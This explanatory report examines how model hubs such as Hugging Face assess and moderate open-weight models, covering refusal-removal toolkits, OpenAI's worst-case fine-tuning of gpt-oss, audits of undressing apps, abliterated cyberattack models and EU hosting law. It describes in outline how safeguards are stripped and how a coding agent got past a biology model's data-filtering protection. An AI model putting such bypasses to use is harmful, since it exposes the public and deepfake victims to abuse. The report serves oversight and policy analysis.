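The product is a rough measure. A model that complied with every request but guessed at random among four options would be 25% accurate, so it would still score 0.25. The method also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on exam questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that it may overestimate the danger if this assumption is false. It could also underestimate the danger, because the software only removes refusals, while a determined group might also teach the model something new.

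The team also could not use the toolkit to remove safeguards from the 405-billion-weight model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, then a serious research machine, and had to fine-tune a compressed version separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) add in an accompanying article, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, that they built the software for chat models, so it may not suit other kinds. Casper and colleagues welcomed the toolkit and a similar one, but noted that results still depend heavily on the attack's settings and that neither toolkit covers all the ways people modify models.

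### What one thorough assessment involved

A month after FAR.AI released its toolkit, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models for several years, along with a more demanding test of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and computer security. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI reports that its internal safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field, even with the company's own advanced training methods.

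OpenAI also had outsiders review the method. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, sent 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven of the 17 were about getting the best performance out of the model, and six were about adding tests. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, one of four biology tests. The o3 model was close to the "High" level and had beaten experts on the other three, so this one test could determine how OpenAI classified a model. OpenAI ran further experiments in response.

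A thorough assessment of gpt-oss-120b took a specialist training team, a large amount of computing and several outside reviewers. An analyst examining an uploaded derivative has none of these, but she can reuse the developer's results. If she confirms that the derivative is gpt-oss-120b with its refusals removed, the developer has already tested a more dangerous version. This doesn't work if the uploader trained the derivative on specialised data or merged it with a stronger model, or if the developer of the original model didn't do such an assessment and publish it.

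### Few developers test for modification

Most developers of open-weight models don't seem to test modified versions of them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular language-model families released in 2025, choosing the most-downloaded model from each of the ten leading organisations on Hugging Face. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of a modified model, and none of the ten mentioned training designed to resist modification. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have done work they did not write up, so the counts cover only what developers disclosed, but unpublished tests don't help someone who has to assess a derivative.

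A larger review had a similar result. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open-weight ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and systematically compare them with how developers evaluated 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. One family fulfilled all four approaches, and most fulfilled none.

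That is a poor record, but the 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, because a family can fail every criterion and still be too weak to help anybody do serious harm. There is also no settled view on how much testing a model deserves. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), an article in Science, observes that regulators have little guidance on when they can justify requiring an evaluation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, proposes the most intensive testing and outside audits only for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and simplified checks for models well below that level. Z.AI has an obvious interest in rules that its own models can meet. Still, the framework now calls tests of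 modified versions a necessary step before release, and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine families whose documents mentioned no such tests.

### Estimating marginal risk

An analyst who has measured a dangerous ability still has to ask what difference the model makes. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much a given risk would rise or fall if somebody released an open-weight model, measured against what closed models and other technologies already allow. It reports broad agreement that this is the right way to judge openness. In symbols,

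marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

The result can be negative, for instance if defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. Kilcher relied on the same idea to defend GPT-4chan.

The second term is the difficult one. OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss-120b with other open models and found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to it without modification. This comparison was cautious, since an attacker could have modified those models too, which would probably have raised their scores. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this approach for relying on "a moving target" and on a company's internal framework, without external oversight. The last point overlooks METR and the other reviewers, though OpenAI did make the decision itself. The moving-target complaint is stronger. Every release raises the baseline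 for the next, so a series of developers can each truthfully report a small addition. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 3% over the last, the total rise would be about 34%. Tse and colleagues also note that small increases compound, and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

Much also depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general index of ability. Criminals could therefore have used a closed model of similar ability about four months before an open release, but with filters, monitoring and account bans that the open model lacks. Because the open model can pose more risk at the same level of ability, the more relevant baseline for misuse is usually the best model that people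 can already run without those controls.

The abliterated derivative needs a narrower comparison because its base is already public. A skilled person can remove the base model's refusals with little effort, so the derivative adds almost nothing for them. Tse and colleagues distinguish such people from ordinary users, who do not modify weights themselves but can download a version somebody else has modified. The derivative may add a great deal for these users, unless many equivalent ones are just as easy to download. The analyst therefore has to know what else is available, and her answer could change within hours.

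Current methods mostly can't quantify the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models. NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed these models in 2024, wrote that doing so would be "extremely difficult" even if one could predict perfectly how well future models would perform. In practice, analysts can sometimes say whether a model is clearly better than the available alternatives at a particular dangerous task, but they often can't tell.

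### When to repeat the assessment

What people can do with a published model changes over time, even if its weights stay the same. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues regard this as one of the more durable protections, because nobody can recover knowledge the model never learned. Yet in one experiment they cite, a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when the experimenters gave it a text containing the answers. Connecting the same model to a good search tool could therefore undo part of the protection.

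A coding agent can have a similar effect. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a test in which an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to get past an open biological model's safeguard, the filtering of its training data. The work took a weekend in March 2026 and cost about as much as a games console. Someone assessing the model the previous year might reasonably have concluded that this required a specialist.

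Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, design, tools or method of release. That rule suits developers, who know when they have changed something. An analyst at a hub would also need to watch for changes elsewhere, such as a new modification method or a better agent, and then work out which of her old conclusions assumed that no such thing existed. It would help if she recorded those assumptions at the time, for example by writing "safe unless connected to search" instead of just "safe".

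### When producing the output would be a crime

All of the tests so far involve running the model and examining its output. An analyst can't do that with a model that somebody may have trained to produce sexual images of children. In many countries, including the UK, generating such an image could be a crime, and a good motive may not protect her. These models still need to be analysed, because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material with AI, according to the November 2025 update to the international report.

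Image-free auditing means examining a model without generating any images. In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), Budd, Joshi and colleagues, several of them mathematicians, studied how to tell whether someone had fine-tuned an image model on illegal pictures. They could not legally generate any images, and they had to allow for uploaders who train a model to respond to disguised words, so that obvious prompts would reveal nothing.

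The models in question are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The prompt steers each step through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This offers several places to look before there is any image. Budd and colleagues propose combining four methods:

- embedding analysis, which studies those numerical representations and might reveal that a meaningless word has acquired a suspicious meaning;
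- trajectory classification, which studies the path the model takes as it removes noise;
- parameter inspection, which looks for traces of the fine-tuning in the weights themselves;
- neural network encoding, which turns the network itself into a form that another program can analyse.

They call the framework promising and recommend controlled experiments to test it. Nobody yet knows how often it would miss a harmful model or wrongly flag a harmless one. The experiments could use a lawful stand-in, such as models fine-tuned on pictures of one dog breed, though a method that works on dog pictures might not work on illegal material. Until then, a hub may have to rely on the model's description, user reports, and specialist organisations legally permitted to handle the material.

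### Three million models and a limited number of analysts

Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an open technical problem. The models vary in design, new ones arrive constantly, and testing modified versions is expensive because the tester has to do some of the training. The group, which includes a researcher at Hugging Face, also acknowledges that hubs like it can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

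Hugging Face has more than 3 million models. In an hour, an analyst can read a model's card, check its base model and try a few prompts. If she spent an hour on each model and worked 1,750 hours a year, the collection would take her about 1,700 years.

Suppose an automatic screen picks out 6,500 models, a number chosen for illustration, and an analyst spends eight hours on each. That comes to 52,000 hours, or about 30 working years. A large company could afford the 30 analysts needed to finish in one year. The estimate leaves out the cost of computing, and eight hours would be far too little for a powerful new base model. SecureBio alone had access to the early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week.

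This reduction depends on how accurate the screen is. Suppose 1,000 of the 3 million models are seriously dangerous and the screen catches 800 of them. To keep the total at 6,500, it can wrongly flag only 5,700 of the 2,999,000 harmless models, an error rate of about 0.19%. Even then, only about one flagged model in eight would be dangerous, and 200 dangerous models would remain online unexamined. At an error rate of 1%, which is still respectable for many automatic classifiers, the screen would flag almost 31,000 models and the work would grow to about 140 years.

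| Assumed workload | Models | Hours each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model, briefly | 3,000,000 | 1 | about 1,700 |
| Screen wrongly flags 0.19% of harmless models | 6,500 | 8 | about 30 |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless models | 30,790 | 8 | about 140 |

New uploads add to this. If 2,000 models arrived each day and the better screen flagged them at the same rate as before, it would flag four or five a day, enough to occupy about seven full-time analysts.

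Better tools can reduce the hours an analysis takes. *DeepSight* (2026), an open-source project, aims to make large-scale safety testing cheap and repeatable. It combines software for measuring how a model behaves with software for examining its internals to find out why. A hub could run something like this on many uploads overnight and have its analysts review only the odd results. It could also avoid a lot of repeated work by recognising exact copies, and by testing a popular base model once, in its worst-case form, before turning to the derivatives.

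That last measure is probably the most useful way to sort models. A screen that relies on names and descriptions would catch careless uploaders but miss an abliterated model with an unremarkable card. A check of the base model is harder to evade because the evidence is in the weights. It would let a hub set aside the great majority of uploads, whose bases are too weak to give serious help with hacking or biology, and review derivatives of the strongest models first. The same rule would be a mistake for sexual images of real people, because a small LoRA file on an old base model is enough to cause the harm.

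Sorting can't make up for a test that doesn't exist or that the analyst isn't legally allowed to run. A score alone also doesn't settle what the hub should do. Tse and colleagues argue that the same ability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well a society could absorb the harm, for example on how quickly its companies patch their software. An analyst might establish in eight hours that the abliterated model can break into an unpatched server and that no other freely available model is as good at it, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough to take the model down.

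## What hubs' own safety teams do and what outside audits found

At a hub, the trust-and-safety team makes that decision. Hugging Face publishes little about its team. Its moderation help page and content policy explain how to complain and what the company may do, but not how many moderators it has or how many models they remove. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, told Transformer in July 2025 that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She did not answer when the reporters asked whether the team searched for such content itself or relied on reports from others.

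The company has said more about the measures its staff can use. Each works for some kinds of model and fails for others.

### User reports

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can report a repository. According to the site's *Moderation* help page, the user picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion on the repository's page. The help page mentions review by the moderation team only for reports about comments.

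The uploader therefore sees the complaint, and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports. This works when the uploader has made an honest mistake, but it works badly when they built the model to do harm. A woman who finds a model of her own face also has to complain publicly on the model's page, unless she knows she can email the company. One advantage of the public threads is that outsiders such as Gorwa and Veale can read the reasons staff give for their decisions.

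Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024), a community article on the company's site, counted 565 reports across 774,384 public models and datasets, or about one for every 1,370. People outside Hugging Face closed most of them. In one case, a user pointed out a missing content warning, and the owner apologised and added it. The article presents these figures as a promising sign that the community can govern itself. They could also mean that few people who come across a harmful model report it. The count leaves out Spaces and emailed reports, and probably also repositories that staff had already deleted, so some of the most serious cases may be missing.

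Reports also depend on somebody objecting. People who download an abliterated model usually wanted one, and have no reason to complain about it.

### Hiding, gating and removing a model

According to the 2023 newsletter, when users flag a model as high risk, staff consider showing it less in feeds and in the list of trending models, asking the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. The current content policy also lets the company suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas, and a separate ConductAtlas record quotes "Unranking the Content" as a possible penalty.

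Making a model less visible on a hub does little to stop people who find it through an outside search tool. In 2025, for example, Transformer described a public tool that searched an archive of Civitai's models and directed users to the copies on Hugging Face. Changing Hugging Face's own rankings would not have affected that tool.

Uploaders can also label a repository "Not For All Audiences", which puts a warning in front of the page. Visitors can click through the warning or turn off all such warnings in their settings. The label protects people who don't want to see violent or sexual material, but not the people depicted in it.

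Gating is only as strict as the uploader makes it. Disabling access does not depend on the uploader's settings, but the uploader can return with another account or a slightly altered file. Closing the account makes more sense than deleting files one by one when one person has uploaded hundreds.

### Licences and automated scans

Hugging Face encourages developers to use Open Responsible AI Licences, which let anyone use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The developers of the language model BLOOM chose one. Such a licence gives the developer legal grounds to complain if somebody misuses the model, but the hub can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. An uploader who wants people to misuse a model is unlikely to attach such terms voluntarily.

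Copyright complaints follow a firmer procedure. The rights holder sends a takedown notice, the uploader may send a counter-notice, and the rights holder then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Staff don't have to judge whether the model is dangerous. But only rights holders can use this procedure, so it is little use to someone who fears an attack.

Automated scans can cover every upload. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from the Australian regulator, describes scanning by the security company Protect AI for malicious code. Some file formats for weights can contain instructions that run as soon as a person loads the file, and those instructions could steal the person's passwords. A scanner can find many such instructions without running the model. It can't detect whether the model would write a virus on request, because that ability lies in the weights and the file may contain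 no malicious code.

### The Oxford study of deepfake models

Since Hugging Face gives few figures, most evidence about enforcement comes from outsiders who examine what is still online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models made to produce images of identifiable people. It called these deepfake models whether or not the images were meant to be sexual. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions.

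On Civitai, they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The 34,439 models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and four-fifths were LoRA files. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. They applied the tag loosely, including to a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. According to guides and model descriptions, making a LoRA file of someone could take as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

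To compare the two hubs, the researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models. They found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Across both sites, 96% depicted women. The figure for Hugging Face is a minimum, because the search covered only models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and left out those with very few downloads. The researchers also set different download thresholds for the two sites, so the ratio between the two counts is only approximate.

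The tags reveal less about sexual intent. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy", but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues think many avoided them for this reason, and some model descriptions support this view, but the number can't be determined from the tags.

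Civitai's rule applied mainly to the example pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could comply by showing a clothed woman and leave users to generate nude images themselves. The site was stricter about child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing it and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and take this as a sign that a hub can enforce a rule if it looks for violations itself. However, their method would have missed a model whose uploader disguised its purpose.

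Hawkins and colleagues also found that uploading was concentrated. The Celebrity models all came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. They suggest banning such users and requiring uploaders to provide evidence of consent before a hub accepts a model of a real person.

Civitai later promised to remove every model in the study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July 2025 users had copied thousands of Civitai's models to Hugging Face. More than a week after that story, Transformer found the models still online. One of them produced sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been available for almost five months.

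The reporters sent Hugging Face the address of every model they had reviewed. The company removed some but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. It did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of the files, and a brief search turned up many more models from the same accounts. The staff had the links, and many file names made the models' purpose clear, so a lack of technical analysis doesn't explain why the models stayed up.

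### The AI Forensics audit of Spaces

The Oxford study counted files available for download. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, looked at Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts an app's files and also provides the computer that runs it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reported the non-profit's findings in July 2026. The researchers focused on sexual images of real people who had not consented, and did not object to AI-generated pornography as such.

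They began with the apps' code. On 25 June they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task and kept those that produced images or video. That left nearly 500, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan to Delangue on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search each Space's source code for any check on users' inputs or the app's outputs.

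Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, checked their output, mostly with a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit images. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The language model may have overlooked some checks, but even if it missed as many as it found, only 6% of the Spaces would have had one. A larger limitation is that a Space's code does not reveal everything about its model, and a model trained to refuse sexual requests could make an app fairly safe without any filter in the code.

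Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested nine models that powered the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by Hugging Face's default search. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in six plain words for an undressed version. Seven of the nine produced one. By contrast, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

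Nine models is a small sample, but a visitor looking for an image editor would probably find these first. The researchers used a single prompt and no tricks, so the two models that did not comply might have complied if the prompt had been worded differently.

To measure how often people try to use image-editing tools to undress others, AI Forensics set up its own Spaces, which looked like ordinary image editors and had no sexual branding. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages from one week. The table gives the percentages they reported and the approximate numbers of requests these imply.

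| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person was a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Target a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involve a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all | 39 |

Most of the rest were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. Few of the people in these pictures were public figures, so a moderation filter that recognises celebrities would have missed nearly all of them.

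The researchers used another AI model, Google's Gemma 4, to classify the requests so that they would not have to read and view everything themselves. They checked a subset by hand but did not publish an error rate. Errors would matter most for the figure on minors, because it is small and age is hard to judge from a picture. If the classifier wrongly put 2% of the other sexual requests into that group, about 15 of the 53 would be mistakes. AI Forensics later wrote in a technical note that up to 4.5% of all requests targeted children, while the audit's percentages imply 4.9%. The difference is a handful of requests, and neither document explains it.

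The researchers also could not tell how many people made the requests, because they deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses, and a user who got an error may have tried again in different words. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people either, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated ones.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable in comparison with Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but less certain for other ordinary editors. People can remove a background with almost any mainstream product but have to look elsewhere when ChatGPT refuses a request, so a new, unknown editor on Hugging Face may attract an unusually large share of sexual requests. The 73% comes from a few Spaces over one week and can't be applied to all 1.5 million Spaces on Hugging Face, many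 of which have nothing to do with pictures. It is still strong evidence that people make sexual requests even to apps that aren't advertised for them.

The audit left out private and gated Spaces, and Hugging Face's moderation may have changed since. It also found public Spaces built specifically to undress a person in a photograph. Searching for demos tagged NSFW brought these up, so a tag that could serve as a warning also helped people find them. Elsewhere on the site, users had posted comparisons that scored undressing services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face.

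### Hugging Face's reply and the detector

AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face's public reply is known mainly from the technology magazine WIRED, whose account Hassan's letter summarises. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on this. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried either measure and what exactly had prevented it. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission is also examining the findings.

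The reply reflects a real difficulty, because a Space can run almost any code its owner writes. One app may take a sentence and return a picture, while another takes a sound file, a spreadsheet or a series of mouse clicks. Some send the work to another company's computers. A single filter for all of them would have to tell prompts from images in the traffic of apps that Hugging Face did not design.

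AI Forensics wants platform-wide filters on inputs and outputs, so that safety does not depend on each developer. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, says Hugging Face could easily do this, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026). On 5 August 2026, the group updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce deepfakes that undress people.

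Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain how it works. NCII, non-consensual intimate imagery, is harder to detect than nudity, because a nude picture of an invented person harms nobody in the same way. The detector has to establish that the output is sexual and that it still shows the person in the original photograph. It can do this in four steps:

1. Send the Space a test picture of a clothed person and a request to undress them.
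2. Compare the face in the result with the face in the test picture. Programs such as ArcFace turn each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists.
3. Check the result for sexual content, either by looking for exposed body parts or by classifying the picture as a whole.
4. Flag the Space if the result passes both tests.

If s measures how similar the two faces are and n how sexual the result is, the detector flags a Space when

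s ≥ t and n ≥ u,

where t and u are thresholds that its operators have to choose. If t is too high, the detector misses a Space that slightly distorts the face, although the victim's friends would still recognise her. If t is too low, it flags a Space that has replaced her with somebody else. Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that the threshold is arbitrary. They also point out that standard nudity detectors would miss some of the requests they logged, in which users wanted a woman in a sexual pose with her clothes on. The method doesn't cover apps that produce a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original photograph to compare.

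The detector has to be able to operate many different apps. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces by Hugging Face's "trending" measure, 83% used Gradio, which Hugging Face has owned since 2021. Gradio is a free framework for building AI demos, and it gives almost every app a standard interface that other programs can send requests to. AI Forensics ran its detector on image-editing Spaces and found several that could undress people. It did not publish how many it found or how often the detector was wrong.

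This is good evidence that Hugging Face can find such apps, but it doesn't fully answer what the company reportedly said. The detector tests an app from time to time, whereas Hugging Face was talking about filtering every request as users make it. An app's owner could change the model the day after a test, or write code that recognises the test picture and returns a harmless result. Still, the same standard interface should make live filtering easier for the Spaces that use it. Hugging Face may be right that no filter could cover every Space, but a filter looks feasible for most of the popular image editors, where AI Forensics found the problem.

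A filter on Spaces would do nothing about the files that the Oxford researchers counted, because people run those on their own machines.

### Models with their refusals removed

Nobody has published a systematic audit of cyberattack models on Hugging Face comparable to AI Forensics' work on Spaces. The most detailed account is a news investigation, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which Transformer published on 11 November. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", and many were still there in November. Heretic is a free program that automatically removes a model's refusals.

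The 6,500 models tagged as abliterated make up about one in 450 on the site. Uploaders add the tags, which don't indicate how strong the base model is. Some of the 6,500 are presumably compressed copies of one another. The count also misses any abliterated model whose uploader left out the tag. It therefore measures how openly people share such models, but is of little use for estimating how many are dangerous.

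Some of the bases are strong, however. Several of the models that Stokel-Walker describes derive from GLM-5.3, which could already write working exploits for Firefox. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of its attempts to exploit known browser flaws. An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

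1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so repeated attempts on a hard one would do worse than this. In a separate test, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

In early October, Hugging Face took down one derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had several models on the site that they described as abliterated or unrestricted. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

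Several other accounts offered models explicitly for offensive cybersecurity, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). No outsider has confirmed that claim. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model advertised for attacks but not the others.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that a hub makes the modified models available to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, argues that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and does not imply that anyone will use it for crime. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose work helped establish the science behind abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

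### Clear rules and unclear ones

Hugging Face left many of these models and apps online, for different reasons. Its policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. That rule is clearly meant to cover a LoRA file of a named actress labelled for use with a pornographic generator, or a Space whose only function is to undress people in photographs. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the site also hosted tools for making nude images of a former Trump cabinet official and other senior US politicians. Leaving these up was a failure to enforce a clear rule, since staff could have identified most of them from names and descriptions. More moderators, a better search or a willingness to ban prolific uploaders would have dealt with them.

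It is less clear whether Hugging Face's policy bans models that reproduce a real person's face but carry no sexual label. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that all such models on Hugging Face probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people. They disagree about whether a model "represents" the person whose face it can produce, which Hugging Face could settle by adding one sentence to the policy.

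The ordinary image editors in the AI Forensics audit raise a similar problem. The rule on consent is mainly about sexual content, which these general tools produce only when a user asks for it. But their owners must also take "appropriate steps" against child sexual exploitation material. An owner whose editor undresses adults on request and checks neither the uploaded picture nor the result seems to fall short of that duty, whatever the owner intended. The company has not said what steps would be enough, so an owner could argue that choosing a model with some built-in refusals was an appropriate step.

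The policy's rule on hacking prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access. A model whose makers advertise its ransomware comes close to clearly breaching that rule. The phrase "offensive security" is weaker evidence of a breach, because the industry uses it for hired testers who break into systems with the owner's permission. The October removal is consistent with a rule about how models are advertised, especially as another abliterated version of the same base model stayed up. If Hugging Face is applying such a rule, an uploader can comply by changing the model's name without changing its weights.

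The policy still doesn't cover an abliterated model that has a neutral name and is built on a strong base model. More moderators would not help, because they would have no standard to apply until Hugging Face decided whether a model's abilities can be a reason for removal and, if so, how strong they must be.

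## What the law requires of hubs and what regulators can examine

Hugging Face has not said whether a model's abilities alone can be a reason to remove it, and the law rarely answers the question. Lawmakers wrote most hosting rules with posts, pictures and shop listings in mind, and most AI rules for the companies that make or use AI. A hub partly resembles both a content host and an AI company. The same laws therefore treat a Space that undresses people in photographs very differently from an abliterated coding model with a neutral card.

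### When a host becomes liable in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. According to its recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it applies to any intermediary that offers services in the EU, wherever it is based. That includes Hugging Face, a New York company.

Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user has stored with it as long as it does not actually know about the content. Once it knows, it has to remove the content or block access quickly. For damages claims, the host also loses its protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The knowledge must concern a specific item, so Hugging Face can be fairly sure that some of its 3 million models are illegal somewhere without becoming liable for any of them. Article 8 stops governments from making it monitor everything it stores.

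Hosts usually learn about a specific item from a complaint, which the DSA calls a notice. The complainant has to explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. Under Article 16, the host is treated as knowing about the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from the notice "without a detailed legal examination".

This works fairly well for the undressing Space. The complainant can send a link, the prompt and a description of what came out, and a moderator can repeat the test in a minute or two. If the complaint is that an abliterated model can break into unpatched servers, the moderator can't confirm it from the page, and checking it could take an analyst a day or more with suitable hardware. Article 16 mentions only a legal examination, so a complainant could argue that a diligent machine-learning company ought to run the technical tests as well.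 A court might accept that for a quick test. But the EU's highest court developed the idea of the "diligent economic operator" in a 2011 case about counterfeit goods on eBay, and requiring laboratory work in response to a complaint would extend that idea a long way. The complainant could run the tests and attach the results, but the hub would then have to trust or repeat them.

Even perfect test results might not be enough to show that a model is illegal, because a dangerous model can be legal. The DSA has no list of forbidden content and relies on other EU and national laws for that. The closest EU law on hacking tools is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It requires countries to punish people who distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such attacks, if they intend somebody to use them that way. An analyst could prove that the abliterated model writes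 working exploits and still have no evidence of its uploader's intent.

The rule also gives hubs a reason not to investigate the models they host. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection merely by investigating in good faith. But if it finds something illegal, that knowledge obliges it to act, while a host that never tested anything can truthfully say it did not know.

It is less clear how far the protection extends to Spaces. The protection covers information that a user provides and the host stores, whereas a Space produces new pictures on computers that Hugging Face supplies. A host can lose protection by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In 2021 the same court held that automatic indexing, search and recommendations do not by themselves amount to such a role. Renting out the machine that makes the picture is a different activity,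 so Hugging Face could not safely assume that the judgment covers it.

The DSA requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, criticises this. It points out that US and UK rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, and objects that the EU system depends on victims finding the material themselves.

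### The threshold of 45 million users

Hosts of every size have some duties under the DSA, such as accepting notices and giving reasons when they remove something. The strictest duties apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their service creates for society, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The risk assessment is the closest thing in the DSA to a duty to analyse hosted models.

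GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in August 2023, about a quarter of the threshold, and the Commission had not designated it. Hugging Face published no comparable figure at the time. Gorwa and Veale cite an outside estimate of about 18 million monthly visits worldwide, which would put it well below the threshold. The 18 million users that Huang announced in September 2026 are also a worldwide total, and would be 40% of the threshold even if they all lived in the EU. The DSA also counts visitors without accounts, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes designation look unlikely on current numbers.

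In 2023, Hugging Face's most popular repositories each showed between 40 and 60 million downloads in the previous month. Gorwa and Veale could not tell exactly what the site was counting, and many of the downloads may have been programs fetching the same file repeatedly.

They also argue that user counts poorly measure a hub's influence, because models reach the public through a much smaller number of developers. If one developer downloads a model and builds it into an app with 10 million users, the hub has gained one user. Nvidia's purchase would not change the result, because the DSA counts each service's users regardless of its owner's size.

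### Whom the AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, mainly regulates providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system when somebody adds parts such as a user interface. On that reading, a Space is a system and a file of weights in a repository is a model.

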